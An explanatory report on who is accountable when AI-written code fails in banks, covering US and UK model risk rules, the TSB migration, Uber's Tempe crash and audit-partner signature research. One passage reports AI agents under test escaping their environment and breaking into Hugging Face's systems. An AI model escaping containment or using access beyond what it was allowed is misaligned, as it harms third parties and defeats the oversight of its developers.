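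The US model owner was named, had a duty to make sure others had checked the model, and had some power to hold it back. The fourth element of accountability, the penalty, was up to her employer. A bank that wanted the model in use could forgive her for approving it too readily, or even reward her if the profits arrived before the losses.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also known as SR 26-2, is shorter and leaves more decisions to each bank. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

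| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is accountable | A model owner, for use and performance | The individual or individuals responsible for key activities |
| Stopping a model | Control staff should have authority to restrict its use | No such provision, though challengers should have the standing to bring about change |
| Use before validation | A temporary exception, subject to other controls | Possible in cases such as urgent business need, with suitable controls |
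| Periodic review | At least once a year | Frequency depends on the model |
| Departing from the guidance | All banks should make their policies consistent with it | Doesn't by itself bring supervisory criticism |

The new text has no "model owner". It still calls for clear roles and "well-defined accountability", and banks can keep their model owners, as many probably will. But a bank could now satisfy the wording by naming one person for development, another for validation and a third for monitoring. If the overdraft model then failed because the bank had used it for small-business accounts, each of the three might correctly say that her own part was in order. An owner under the 2011 text couldn't easily have said that, because she was accountable for both how the model worked and how the bank used it.

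The agencies have kept effective challenge but describe it slightly differently. The challengers need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get a model changed. On validation, the agencies now regard the rigour of the review as more important than where the reviewers sit in the organisation. This is reasonable, since a separate validation department can approve models without proper scrutiny as easily as anyone else. But an examiner can see from an organisation chart whether validators report to the people whose models they check, while judging how rigorously they review those models takes much longer.

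The agencies also stated that non-compliance with the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act when poor control of models leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. A bank that names no owner for its overdraft model therefore shouldn't expect a reprimand for that alone. An examiner would have to show that poor control of the model had led to such a violation or practice, which will often be easier after customers have lost money.

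Much of the software in a bank falls outside the guidance. The 2026 definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories. It excludes rule-based software that applies no such theory, such as code that charges £5 whenever an account goes below zero. The engineer's four hundred lines would therefore probably be out of scope, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

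Generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some autonomy, are also out of scope because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". The exclusion applies to those systems as models, so if a coding agent rewrites a conventional credit-scoring model, the scoring model is presumably still in scope and the bank should still validate it. But the guidance doesn't cover the agent, so it offers no specific help on how far the validator can rely on the agent's explanation of its changes.

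American Banker's opinion article *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complains that bankers must sort out many concerns about agentic AI for themselves. The OCC bulletin that announced the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), had already promised a joint request by the agencies for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future", but it doesn't seem to have appeared by early December 2026. The FDIC, one of the three agencies, has separately asked for comments on how it examines banks' technology, including the threats from agentic AI, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

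In October 2026, before the request, examiners at the three agencies were already asking banks how they limit AI agents, who approves what the agents do and how the bank can shut them down, according to unnamed sources who spoke to Reuters. Khaleej Times carried the story as *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The agencies declined to comment.

The OCC then issued a framework for its examiners on 4 November and announced it in *Super Intelligence* (2026). A recent executive order uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, including fairly ordinary AI. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the framework as the first from a federal bank regulator to deal specifically with AI, and its language as largely permissive.

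The central idea of the OCC (2026) framework is that a bank might apply stronger controls where a failure would do more damage, however simple the technology. A basic rule-following agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. By that reasoning, a bank should worry about the overdraft change because it affects a hundred thousand customers, even if the code is simple.

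A bank "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI, according to another law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework therefore brings back the owner as an option. It also distinguishes a person who approves an output before the bank uses it from a person who monitors the system while it runs. The monitor needs both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. This is a useful test for approvers too, since an engineer who has two minutes to review each change has the authority to stop it but little practical ability to tell whether to.

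The OCC used AI to help prepare the framework. The agency states in a footnote that "a human" reviewed, edited and approved the content, but it does not name that person.

### The British senior manager

The United Kingdom made individuals liable by statute after the 2008 financial crisis. In 2013 the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, a committee of members of both Houses, concluded that senior bankers had escaped responsibility by pleading ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Parliament responded with the Senior Managers Regime, which began in March 2016. Two regulators run it: the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that oversees banks' financial soundness, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat customers and markets.

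A regulator must approve a bank's chief executive, chief risk officer or head of operations before the person takes up the role, and the bank must submit a statement of what she is responsible for. If something goes wrong in an area on her statement, she can't easily claim that it was somebody else's responsibility. Like the QP, she is designated in advance, but her responsibility covers a whole area of the bank, while the QP's signature covers one batch.

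The PRA applied the idea to models in SS1/23, its 2023 statement of model risk management principles, which took effect in May 2024 for banks that use their own models to calculate regulatory capital. Paragraph 2.12 defines the model owner much as the 2011 US guidance does. Paragraphs 3.5 and 3.6 make a senior manager responsible for the whole framework, while owners stay responsible for their own models. The senior manager must ensure that the bank has workable policies, assigns the roles, validates its models independently and fixes the problems that validators find.

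SS1/23 also covers more software than the new US guidance. Its definition of a model includes methods with qualitative output, so a language model that summarises a borrower's prospects could count. Under SS1/23, banks should also consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based systems that materially affect business decisions, even if they don't classify those systems as models. This could well include a complex set of rules that determines charges for every customer, though simple overdraft code might still fall outside.

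To penalise a senior manager for a model failure in her area, a regulator has to prove that the bank broke a regulatory requirement, that she was responsible for managing the activity concerned, and that she didn't take the steps someone in her position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament originally legislated to make senior managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but replaced that rule in 2016 after the industry objected.

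Suppose the overdraft model fails and the bank overcharges customers. The senior manager could defend herself by showing that she had funded a competent validation team, read its report, and set a deadline for fixing the one serious problem it found. She would be in trouble if she had left the report in her inbox for five months. She could defend herself, or be faulted, without having understood the model's equations.

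If a regulator proves its case against a senior manager, it can fine her, ban her from senior roles, or both. The FCA's rules forbid a firm from paying a fine the FCA has imposed on one of its employees. She can still lose less than the penalty suggests, or much more, depending on whether another bank will hire her afterwards.

The engineer who approves the overdraft code isn't a senior manager, but at a UK bank she would already have some personal liability. The FCA's basic conduct rules apply to nearly everyone who works in a bank except ancillary staff such as cleaners and receptionists, and one of them requires due skill, care and diligence. In principle, the FCA could act against an engineer who approved a customer-facing change without looking at it. The risk department's proposal would therefore make an existing, rather remote liability more specific. She may not know about this liability,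 in which case it can't affect how she reviews code.

### Carlos Abarca and the TSB migration

The fine on Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the British bank TSB, shows how a regulator applies the reasonable steps test to someone who relied on other people's technical work. TSB was still using computer systems that belonged to its former owner, Lloyds. It hired SABIS, an IT company owned by its new Spanish parent, Sabadell, to build and run a replacement platform. SABIS relied on many subcontractors.

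TSB moved its customers to the new platform over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but the platform didn't work properly. Customers couldn't get into their accounts, some saw other people's accounts, and the problems affected every branch. TSB didn't return to normal until December, and it paid £32.7 million in compensation.

Before the move, SABIS confirmed to TSB in writing that it was ready to operate the platform, and TSB took this into account when it decided to go ahead. The PRA later found that the confirmation depended partly on assurances from SABIS's subcontractors, and that some of what TSB received described what suppliers expected or intended rather than showing that they had finished the work.

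Abarca was the approved senior manager responsible for TSB's technology, including its arrangements with SABIS. In April 2023 the PRA found that he hadn't taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised the outsourcing properly. Its main criticisms were that TSB should have formally reassessed whether SABIS could do the job as the programme went on, particularly after the original plan slipped in 2017, and that Abarca should have got better assurance that SABIS was ready. The PRA said he should have asked what SABIS's confirmation was based on and what its subcontractors had established.

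He didn't have to test the platform himself. The PRA accepted that a chief information officer depends on specialists, as the European rules accept that a QP depends on colleagues, but it faulted him for how he relied on those specialists. A supplier's statement that it is ready should prompt a request for test results and can't replace them, especially when the supplier belongs to the same group and wants the project to finish.

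The law firm Slaughter and May, which reviewed the failure for TSB's board in 2019, found that performance testing had covered only one of the two data centres that would run the platform. The two were supposed to be identical but were configured differently. Someone who asked where the tests had been run might have discovered the gap without special knowledge of the code. They could also have received a confident but incomplete answer, so better questions might not have stopped the migration.

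An engineer whose AI reviewer reports that a change is "ready to merge" is in a comparable position. She can ask which cases the tests covered, whether the AI system that wrote the change also wrote the tests, and what the reviewer couldn't check. The comparison is limited, because Abarca had many months to work on one enormous release, a staff to help him and the option of delaying it, while the engineer may have thirty changes to approve in a morning.

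The PRA fined Abarca £81,620, after a 30% discount because he agreed to settle, but didn't ban him. TSB's own fines from the two regulators, announced in December 2022, came to £48.65 million, almost 600 times as much. The ratio is a poor measure of deterrence, because shareholders bore TSB's fines while Abarca was penalised personally. For a senior banker, a fine of this size may matter less than a public finding of failure that every future employer can read.

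His penalty also came almost five years after the migration. A reviewer deciding whether to spend another hour on a release has to weigh that hour against a sanction that is unlikely, probably far off and dependent on what investigators later conclude she knew. The written warning or missed bonus that a US model owner might face is a smaller penalty, but it could come within months.

### Enforcement and reform

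Penalties under the regime have been rare. The two regulators imposed the first in 2018, when they fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, a total of £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In 2023 the FCA also fined and banned him over a letter Barclays had sent about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Staley had approved the letter, which contained misleading statements, though he hadn't drafted it. A tribunal upheld the ban in 2025 and reduced the fine to about £1.1 million.

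In the case of the letter, an individual answered for a document that others wrote and he approved. The case was easy to prove because the statements concerned his own life, so he could tell without an expert whether they were true. Someone who approves a technical change can usually say that she didn't know about the fault, and the regulator must then show that she should have found out. The Abarca case is much closer to that situation, and few cases have been like it.

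A small number of fines could mean that senior managers have become more careful, or that regulators find these cases slow and difficult to win. The number alone can't show which is true. It also leaves out managers who left quietly during an investigation and changes that a manager blocked for fear of being fined.

In a PRA evaluation published in December 2020, nearly all the firms surveyed said the regime had improved behaviour. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since the firms were telling their own supervisor what they thought of its rules. The evaluation also didn't compare how many faults senior managers caught before and after 2016. In its 2019 review of banks, the FCA found that many firms couldn't explain what a breach of the conduct rules would look like in their own business. An engineer at such a firm would struggle to work out what due care required of her, whatever the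 penalty for failing to take it.

The government has since focused on reducing the regime's burden on firms. In July 2025 the Treasury and the two regulators consulted on changes intended to halve it, and a first set of reforms followed in April 2026. The proposals mostly concerned how firms appoint and certify people. For example, they would give a firm more time to seek approval for a stand-in when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and reduce the number of roles that need approval in advance. The consultation didn't propose abolishing the reasonable steps test, so an executive in Abarca's position would still face much the same questions.

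### Who answers for AI in a UK bank

The UK has no separate senior manager for AI. The PRA and FCA raised the possibility in a 2022 discussion paper, and most respondents thought a new AI responsibility wouldn't help. The senior manager responsible for an activity is therefore also responsible for the AI used in it. The head of operations usually answers for technology, the chief risk officer for risk controls, and a business head for how the bank treats customers in their area. If an AI-made change produces wrong overdraft charges, all three might have some responsibility, and the bank's statements of responsibilities should show how they divide it.

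That settles who must take reasonable steps, but not what those steps are. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authorities for waiting to see how AI would develop in finance. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should obtain about AI that could harm consumers.

This question is hard for a bank that releases thousands of AI-made changes a month. A head of operations can't review them all, and nobody expects her to. Following the Abarca decision, she would at least need to know what the approvals in her department are based on. If the engineers approve 99% of changes, she could ask how many planted faults they catch, and have someone measure it if nobody has. If she is told that an automated reviewer checks everything, she should want to see its error rate on the bank's own code, measured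 by someone other than the vendor.

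## Three views of what personal liability does to review

People who have studied accidents, fraud and bank failures disagree about whether approvals at a UK bank would improve if the engineers who give them faced fines. Some think people check properly only when they can't count on someone else having done it. Others think the threat of fines mainly gives the firm someone to blame. Many economists would rather make the firm pay, since it decides how many changes an engineer has to approve in a morning.

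### One person who can't point at the others

The case for personal liability starts from how people behave when they share responsibility. *Changing banking for good* (2013), the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards report that led to Britain's Senior Managers Regime, says senior bankers so often pleaded ignorance because they knew they wouldn't be punished for what they couldn't see, and so "promptly donned the blindfolds". Their other excuse was that decisions were collective. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

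Both excuses are sensible responses to a bad rule. If a banker becomes responsible for a problem by noticing it, she is better off not looking. If regulators instead make her responsible for the whole area in advance, ignorance no longer protects her, so she has a reason to find out what is going on.

Adding reviewers doesn't help much if each relies on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer who thinks she is the only reviewer catches half of the serious faults. Three engineers who each worked that hard, and whose misses were unrelated, would together miss only one fault in eight. But if each assumes that the other two are checking and catches just 20%, together they miss 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, which is slightly more than the single engineer would miss.

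Banks had a similar arrangement called the "three lines of defence". Front-line staff controlled the risks they took, risk and compliance officers checked them, and internal auditors checked everyone. The Commission concluded that this arrangement had blurred responsibility and given banks a false sense of security, and that much of it had become box-ticking. An AI-made change can pass through a similar sequence of tests, automated review and human approval, and each stage gives the people at the next one a reason to check less carefully.

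The Prudential Regulation Authority applied similar reasoning to models in SS1/23. It expects stronger accountability to make senior managers and boards more engaged with model risk, and that engagement to make banks manage the risk better. This is plausible, but it is a prediction, not a measured effect. It also concerns senior managers and boards, and a board could spend more time discussing model risk without validators examining models any more closely.

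Legal theory offers a reason to penalise someone who didn't create the fault. Kraakman (1986) asked in *Gatekeepers* when the law should impose liability on people who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but might be able to prevent the misconduct. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are standard examples. An accountant can refuse to sign a company's accounts, which makes it hard for the company to raise money.

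Penalising a gatekeeper makes most sense when the main wrongdoer is hard to deter. An AI system that writes faulty code is an extreme case, because no court can fine or imprison it. The engineer who approves the code is the nearest human who can block the code.

But this only works if the gatekeeper can find the fault with reasonable effort and expense, and the firm can't take the change to somebody less fussy. The penalty must also outweigh whatever she gains by agreeing, without being so heavy that she refuses everything. The overdraft engineer risks more by making herself unpopular than an accountant with many clients does, because she has only one employer.

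Supporters of personal liability can therefore answer the complaint that a liable signatory is just a scapegoat by agreeing that some would be and choosing a different signatory. The Commission recommended that formal responsibilities match "the realities of power and influence" in a bank. Its strictest rules would cover only the people who really run the bank. A wider group, whose actions could seriously harm the bank or its customers, would face lighter rules, and junior staff with very little autonomy would fall outside both. By this standard, if the engineer can't hold up a release, the risk department has picked the wrong person. It should look for someone who can, perhaps the head of engineering, even though he is further from the code.

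They also argue against penalising only the firm, because shareholders bear a corporate fine, while the people who made the decisions may have collected their bonuses and left. The Commission thought that past fines had been "pitiful" next to what banks gained from misconduct. It described many bankers as making a one-way bet, in which they won a lot if things went well and slightly less if things went badly. A personal penalty that still applies after they leave gives them more to lose if things go badly.

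Lawmakers have cautiously applied parts of this idea to technology companies. An early version of New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most powerful AI models, required large developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Being designated does not by itself make someone personally liable.

British MPs went further in April 2026, backing criminal liability for senior executives whose companies fail to remove intimate images shared without consent (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*). In the same debate, they rejected proposals to criminalise the developers of harmful chatbots. Neither the New York text nor the MPs' vote would require one person to sign off on an AI release and be accountable for it.

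### People who absorb the blame

The person named on the record may have had very little control over what went wrong. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares her to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. As the nearest human operator, she takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the reactor's water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted.

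The operators certainly made the accident worse, and early headlines blamed human error. But the operators erred because their instruments misled them, and the plant's managers had put up with a troublesome pipe for weeks rather than shut down the reactor.

The crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009, followed a similar pattern. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, meaning that its wings no longer produced enough lift. The nose was now so high that the computer rejected the sensor readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Lowering the nose was the right way to recover, but whenever a pilot did so, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

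American news coverage focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus had recognised the sensor problem and begun replacing the sensors, but hadn't yet reached this aircraft.

How regulators certify autopilots is especially relevant to a signatory. According to Elish, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, even if a startled person can't do anything useful in that time. US rules also make the pilot directly responsible for the aircraft, so if the handover goes badly, only the pilot can officially have failed.

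A bank could easily put the overdraft engineer in the same position. If the AI system's code passes its tests and the automated reviewer runs every check on its list, but the change then overcharges customers, she is the only one who can be faulted. Firms may create such positions almost by accident. Corporate Compliance Insights describes a growing number of compliance and risk leaders who have become the "named AI accountability owner" without applying for the job or changing title.

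Operators don't always take the blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses while indicating to the technician that it hadn't delivered the dose. Journalists and plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. Elish thinks this was partly because investigators had spent months on the case before the public heard of it, and partly because the technician had no way of knowing about the fault. A signature makes it harder for the engineer to argue that she couldn't have known, because it suggests that she had a chance to look, even if she had only two minutes.

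Critics of medical AI call a doctor who must sign off on an AI system's readings a "liability sink". Suppose the system finds no tumour on a scan. If the doctor accepts the reading and it is wrong, the patient's lawyer will ask why she didn't use her own judgment, and if she overrules it and it was right, he will ask why she ignored a system that usually outperforms doctors. The developer can argue in court that its product only advises and the doctor decides. Signing makes her liable but doesn't help her tell correct readings from wrong ones.

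A rule requiring human approval can reduce safety. A hospital that would otherwise reject a system that is wrong 5% of the time might accept it because a doctor will check every result. If the doctor rarely catches the errors, patients are worse off than if the hospital had rejected the system.

Safety researchers also worry that fear of blame will stop people from reporting mistakes. Suppose the engineer approves the overdraft change on Monday and discovers on Thursday that it overcharges 5,000 customers a day. If she reports it immediately, she protects the customers it would overcharge from Friday onwards, but she also creates the first evidence against herself. If she says nothing, perhaps nobody will trace the fault to her, but the firm keeps overcharging customers and doesn't learn how the fault got through. American aviation tries to avoid this with a confidential scheme, run by NASA,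 to which pilots can report their own mistakes. Unless a report concerns an accident or a crime, the aviation regulator can't use it to punish the pilot who made it.

Supporters of personal liability recognise the danger. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted regulators to show leniency when a firm promptly reports and corrects a minor, inadvertent breach. It also warned that a possible criminal trial can delay disclosure of what went wrong. But the engineer's breach isn't minor, so this leniency wouldn't reassure her.

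When three reviewers each leave the work to the other two, someone who accepts Elish's argument could name one of them as responsible, give her the time and power to refuse, and protect her if she reports her own mistake. The firm could reserve punishment for recklessness. This is compatible with Elish's argument, which accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable for what machines do. Elish objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and not the designer's.

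Her evidence is limited, though, because she chose her cases to illustrate a pattern and was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. The cases show that operators can take more blame than they deserve, but not how often this happens or whether operators would be more or less careful if nobody could punish them.

### Who answered for the death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark street in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. A camera showed her looking down until moments before the impact. Police said she had been streaming a television programme, according to *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty*.

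The car had also failed, because its software didn't recognise Herzberg as a pedestrian. The modified Volvo's own safety features would probably have stopped it in time, but they were off while Uber's software was driving. Fortune (2019) reports from the findings of federal investigators that Uber had disabled the automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" and relied on a single operator to intervene instead.

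Within days, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and didn't rule out charges against the driver, Vasquez. Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019) explains that the case then moved to another county because Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once joined Uber in a public safety campaign. In March 2019 the second county's prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further.

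Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (WSIU, 2023). Nobody who had designed the software or decided to disable the braking faced charges.

Supporters of personal liability can fairly say that Vasquez was more than a scapegoat. Her only job was to watch the road, and the US National Transportation Safety Board named her failure to do so as the main cause of the crash, according to Motor Authority. However, any driver who kills someone through inattention risks prison, and that risk hadn't kept her eyes on the road. A single case can't show that liability fails, since nobody counts the safety drivers who paid attention out of fear.

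Elish questions whether Uber should have given anyone such a role. People who monitor a machine that nearly always works stop paying close attention, and they are bad at taking over suddenly. Google's self-driving project had already abandoned designs that handed difficult situations to a human, because it didn't think it could reasonably solve that problem. The safety board also criticised Uber for supervising its test drivers poorly. Vasquez can deserve punishment for failing at her job even if Uber should never have designed the job that way.

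Uber did face some consequences. It settled with Herzberg's family and shut down its testing in Arizona. But only Uber could have turned the braking back on, put a second person in the car, or used the camera to find out which drivers weren't watching the road. This is why people who favour holding firms liable want the company to pay the most.

### Sending the bill to the firm

The engineer who approves the overdraft code controls how closely she reads it, but the bank controls how many changes she reads, how good the tests are, whether independent experts verify the results, and whether to release the change. Economists generally want to place liability on whoever can reduce the risk most cheaply, and for most of these precautions that is the bank.

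Suppose a bad change would overcharge 100,000 customers by £50 each, or £5 million in total. Better testing would cost £200,000 a year and cut the annual chance of such a failure from 10% to 2%. If the bank has to repay its customers, the tests save it £400,000 a year on average, twice what they cost, so it should buy them. If only the engineer is liable, and she has £100,000 in savings, the same tests save her £8,000 a year on average, so she wouldn't buy them even if she could afford to.

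Economists call a person in her position "judgment-proof" because a court can't collect more than she has, so raising her fine from £100,000 to £5 million has almost no effect. A ban or a prison sentence could still frighten her, but it wouldn't fund any testing.

Firm liability can also affect how much the firm releases. Under strict liability, a bank pays for every harmful change, including those that careful reviewers miss, so it has a reason to release fewer risky changes. Under a fault rule, a bank that reviews every change to the required standard doesn't pay for those misses, so it can double the number of changes, and roughly double the harm, without paying more in damages. This difference matters at a company like Anthropic, where the number of changes is growing quickly.

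The engineer still has reason to care. A bank that stands to lose £5 million can plant faults to find out which reviewers skim, then retrain them, cut their bonuses or give them less to read. It can do this within weeks, and it knows far more about their work than a court would five years later.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, has published a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make developers of the most powerful AI models liable, regardless of fault, if a model caused catastrophic harm, such as 100 deaths or more than $1 billion of property damage within a year. A developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the model had acted autonomously. In its summary of the bill, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims can't prove carelessness when only a few labs have the evidence, and that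 the smaller companies that build on these models have little ability to test or fix them.

The bill therefore exempts companies that only use a model. A bank that used one to write its overdraft code would have no liability under the bill, and £5 million of overcharging is far below the threshold anyway. Ordinary law would still apply to the bank.

However, the bill could make some individuals liable. Its definition of a developer includes any person who controls the company through day-to-day authority over developing, evaluating or releasing its models. It exempts passive investors and board members without that authority. On a plain reading, a founder who controls the company and decides what it releases could be liable for the whole sum, no matter how careful she had been. An engineer who approves individual changes almost certainly couldn't be, because she doesn't control the company.

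Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, proposes a criminal offence for firms. Prosecutors would have to prove that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a set threshold and that the firm had developed and deployed the system, including for internal use. The firm would have a defence if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe adapted the proposal from a British offence of failing to prevent fraud. The defence puts the burden of proof on the party that holds the evidence, much as the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted senior bankers to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps.

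Slabe thinks a new offence is necessary because courts usually convict a company through a human with a guilty mind. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 widened that route to cover more kinds of crime and a broader group of senior managers, according to New Law Journal's *Corporate crackdown puts senior managers on notice* (2026), but an AI system isn't a manager.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Slabe argues that no existing offence squarely fits what they did. Hugging Face didn't sue but formed a partnership with OpenAI to repair the damage, which Slabe considers a rational choice for a smaller company that depends on others in the industry. Liability to the victim therefore had little effect, at least in public. A rule requiring someone to sign for code changes wouldn't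 have stopped the agents, because no human approved their actions one by one, though somebody presumably approved a test with reduced safeguards.

The choice between strict liability and a precautions defence affects how hard a firm looks for its own faults. Under strict liability, a firm that investigates thoroughly may create evidence that helps other people sue it, whereas a precautions defence rewards the firm for keeping good evidence of its testing. A companion bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would point courts to human control mechanisms, safety protocols and rigorous testing before deployment. Firms would have a strong reason to make review substantive if courts asked how many planted faults the reviewers caught, but nominal review would be enough if courts accepted a log full of approvals.

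Supporters of personal liability object that companies treat fines as a cost of business. One answer is to increase the fines and take part of them from people's pay. The Commission itself proposed taking a significant proportion of a bank's fines from staff pay, including that of managers and colleagues as well as the people directly involved. That would give the engineer's whole department a reason to care about her workload.

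Elish's argument suggests a different worry, that the firm will pay the fine and sack the engineer. It might, but it would still have to repay the £5 million, and her replacement would face the same queue with the same tests. Sacking her doesn't make the next failure less likely, so a firm that wants to avoid another bill has to change something else.

Firm liability is weakest against very large harms. A company, like a person, can be unable to pay the damages it owes, and its shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If an AI developer worth $10 billion risks causing $100 billion of damage, it faces at most a tenth of the cost. Personal liability for the people who decide on releases wouldn't cover the remaining $90 billion, but it might make them more cautious. A signatory who can stop a release before it causes damage might have the same effect.

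### Four questions that would settle much of the argument

People who favour a liable signatory expect that naming someone will make her more careful. Experiments on accountability can test this if they count the faults she finds as well as the effort she makes. A worried engineer might spend an extra hour writing a better justification for her decision, which would protect only her. If being named is enough to make her check just as well without a penalty, the penalty adds only fear and a reason to hide mistakes.

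Even if naming an accountable reviewer works for three changes a week, it may not work for thirty in a morning, especially if the AI system is nearly always right. If the reviewer becomes careless under that load, a larger fine won't make her careful again. Normally only the firm can shorten the queue or pay for more reviewers. If she remains careful, the economists have underestimated what an individual can contribute.

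Liability also makes sense only if she could have found the fault. An engineer might understand every one of the four hundred lines and still miss how they interact with code written ten years ago. If a competent reviewer with enough time would catch the problem, the threat of a fine gives the engineer a good reason to insist on that time. If even that reviewer would miss it, the fine punishes the engineer for bad luck, and Elish's description fits her well. The firm would then need a way to verify the change that doesn't depend on one person understanding it.

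People also disagree about who should sign, and for what. An engineer could promise that each change is sound, as a Qualified Person does for a batch. Alternatively, someone more senior could promise that the tests, automated reviewers and workload limits are good enough to catch most bad changes. The choice is partly about fairness, since nobody should have to promise what they can't know. But firms could also measure under which arrangement reviewers catch more faults. A bank could plant the same faults in the queues of two similar teams, have engineers sign for each change in one and a manager sign for the process in the other, and count the faults each team lets through.

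## Does being named make people check more carefully?

The closest thing to a test comes from accounting, where several governments began naming individual reviewers on a known date. When an accounting firm audits a company, one partner leads the work and decides whether the accounts deserve a clean opinion. Like the overdraft engineer, she examines other people's work, usually finds it acceptable and can refuse to approve it. In some countries she used to sign only in the firm's name. Researchers can compare audits from before and after a rule that identifies her, and if nothing else changed, the difference is the effect of naming her.

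Researchers can't directly observe how good an audit was, so they look for signs in the company's accounts, most commonly abnormal accruals. Accruals are the gap between a company's reported profit and the cash it received. Much of this gap is legitimate. For example, a shop that sells a sofa on credit in December records the profit that month but doesn't receive the cash until January. Researchers estimate how large the gap should be for a company of that kind and treat the rest as abnormal, a possible sign that managers stretched the numbers and the auditor let them. But an honest company can also have abnormal accruals in an unusual year.

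### Audit partners in three countries

In the United Kingdom, the lead partner has had to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared the first year under the rule with the year before. Abnormal accruals fell, and companies became less likely to meet an earnings threshold; meeting one can indicate manipulated profits. Auditors formally objected to more accounts. They also charged more, which could mean that partners did more work or wanted payment for extra risk.

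Carcello and Li then compared the British companies with matched companies in the United States and elsewhere in Europe. In one such test, with 2,104 observations, abnormal accruals (those that are hard to explain) fell by 0.041 more in Britain. Researchers usually measure accruals as a share of total assets, so for a company with £100 million of assets the extra fall would be about £4.1 million.

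The main weakness is the timing, because the first signed audits covered the months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when company finances were highly volatile. Foreign companies are a fair comparison only if the crisis affected their accounts in the same way. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information*, found that analysts had better information about British companies after the rule, partly because audits had improved. This is some support, but it has the same timing problem because it concerns the same rule.

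The Netherlands also began to require a personal signature. In *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate*, Blay, Notbohm, Schelleman and colleagues (2014) compared it with the United Kingdom, which didn't adopt signatures at the same time, and found no substantial change on several measures of quality. They accept that a null result can't prove there was no effect, but their calculations suggest that they would have noticed one large enough to matter economically. A modest improvement would be easy to miss because the Netherlands has far fewer listed companies than Britain.

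Since 31 January 2017, American accounting firms have had to name the audit partner on Form AP, which the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), publishes on its website. Firms have up to 35 days to file it after the audit report first appears in a company's filing. The partner does not have to sign the report, which carries only the firm's signature.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose significantly in the first year audit partners were named, and that audits finished sooner. Cunningham, Li, Stein and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, found some of the same improvement when comparing each company with itself a year earlier, in samples of 2,203 to 3,226 companies. But anything else that happened in 2017 could also have caused the improvement.

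They therefore looked for companies that the rule shouldn't have affected. They found 167 large ones that had already named their audit partner in published material from the annual shareholders' meeting, so Form AP revealed little new. A separate comparison group was companies whose audit reports came out in the seven months before the rule began. If naming made partners more careful, audits by the newly named partners should have improved more than the comparison audits. The difference was not statistically significant on eight of nine measures.

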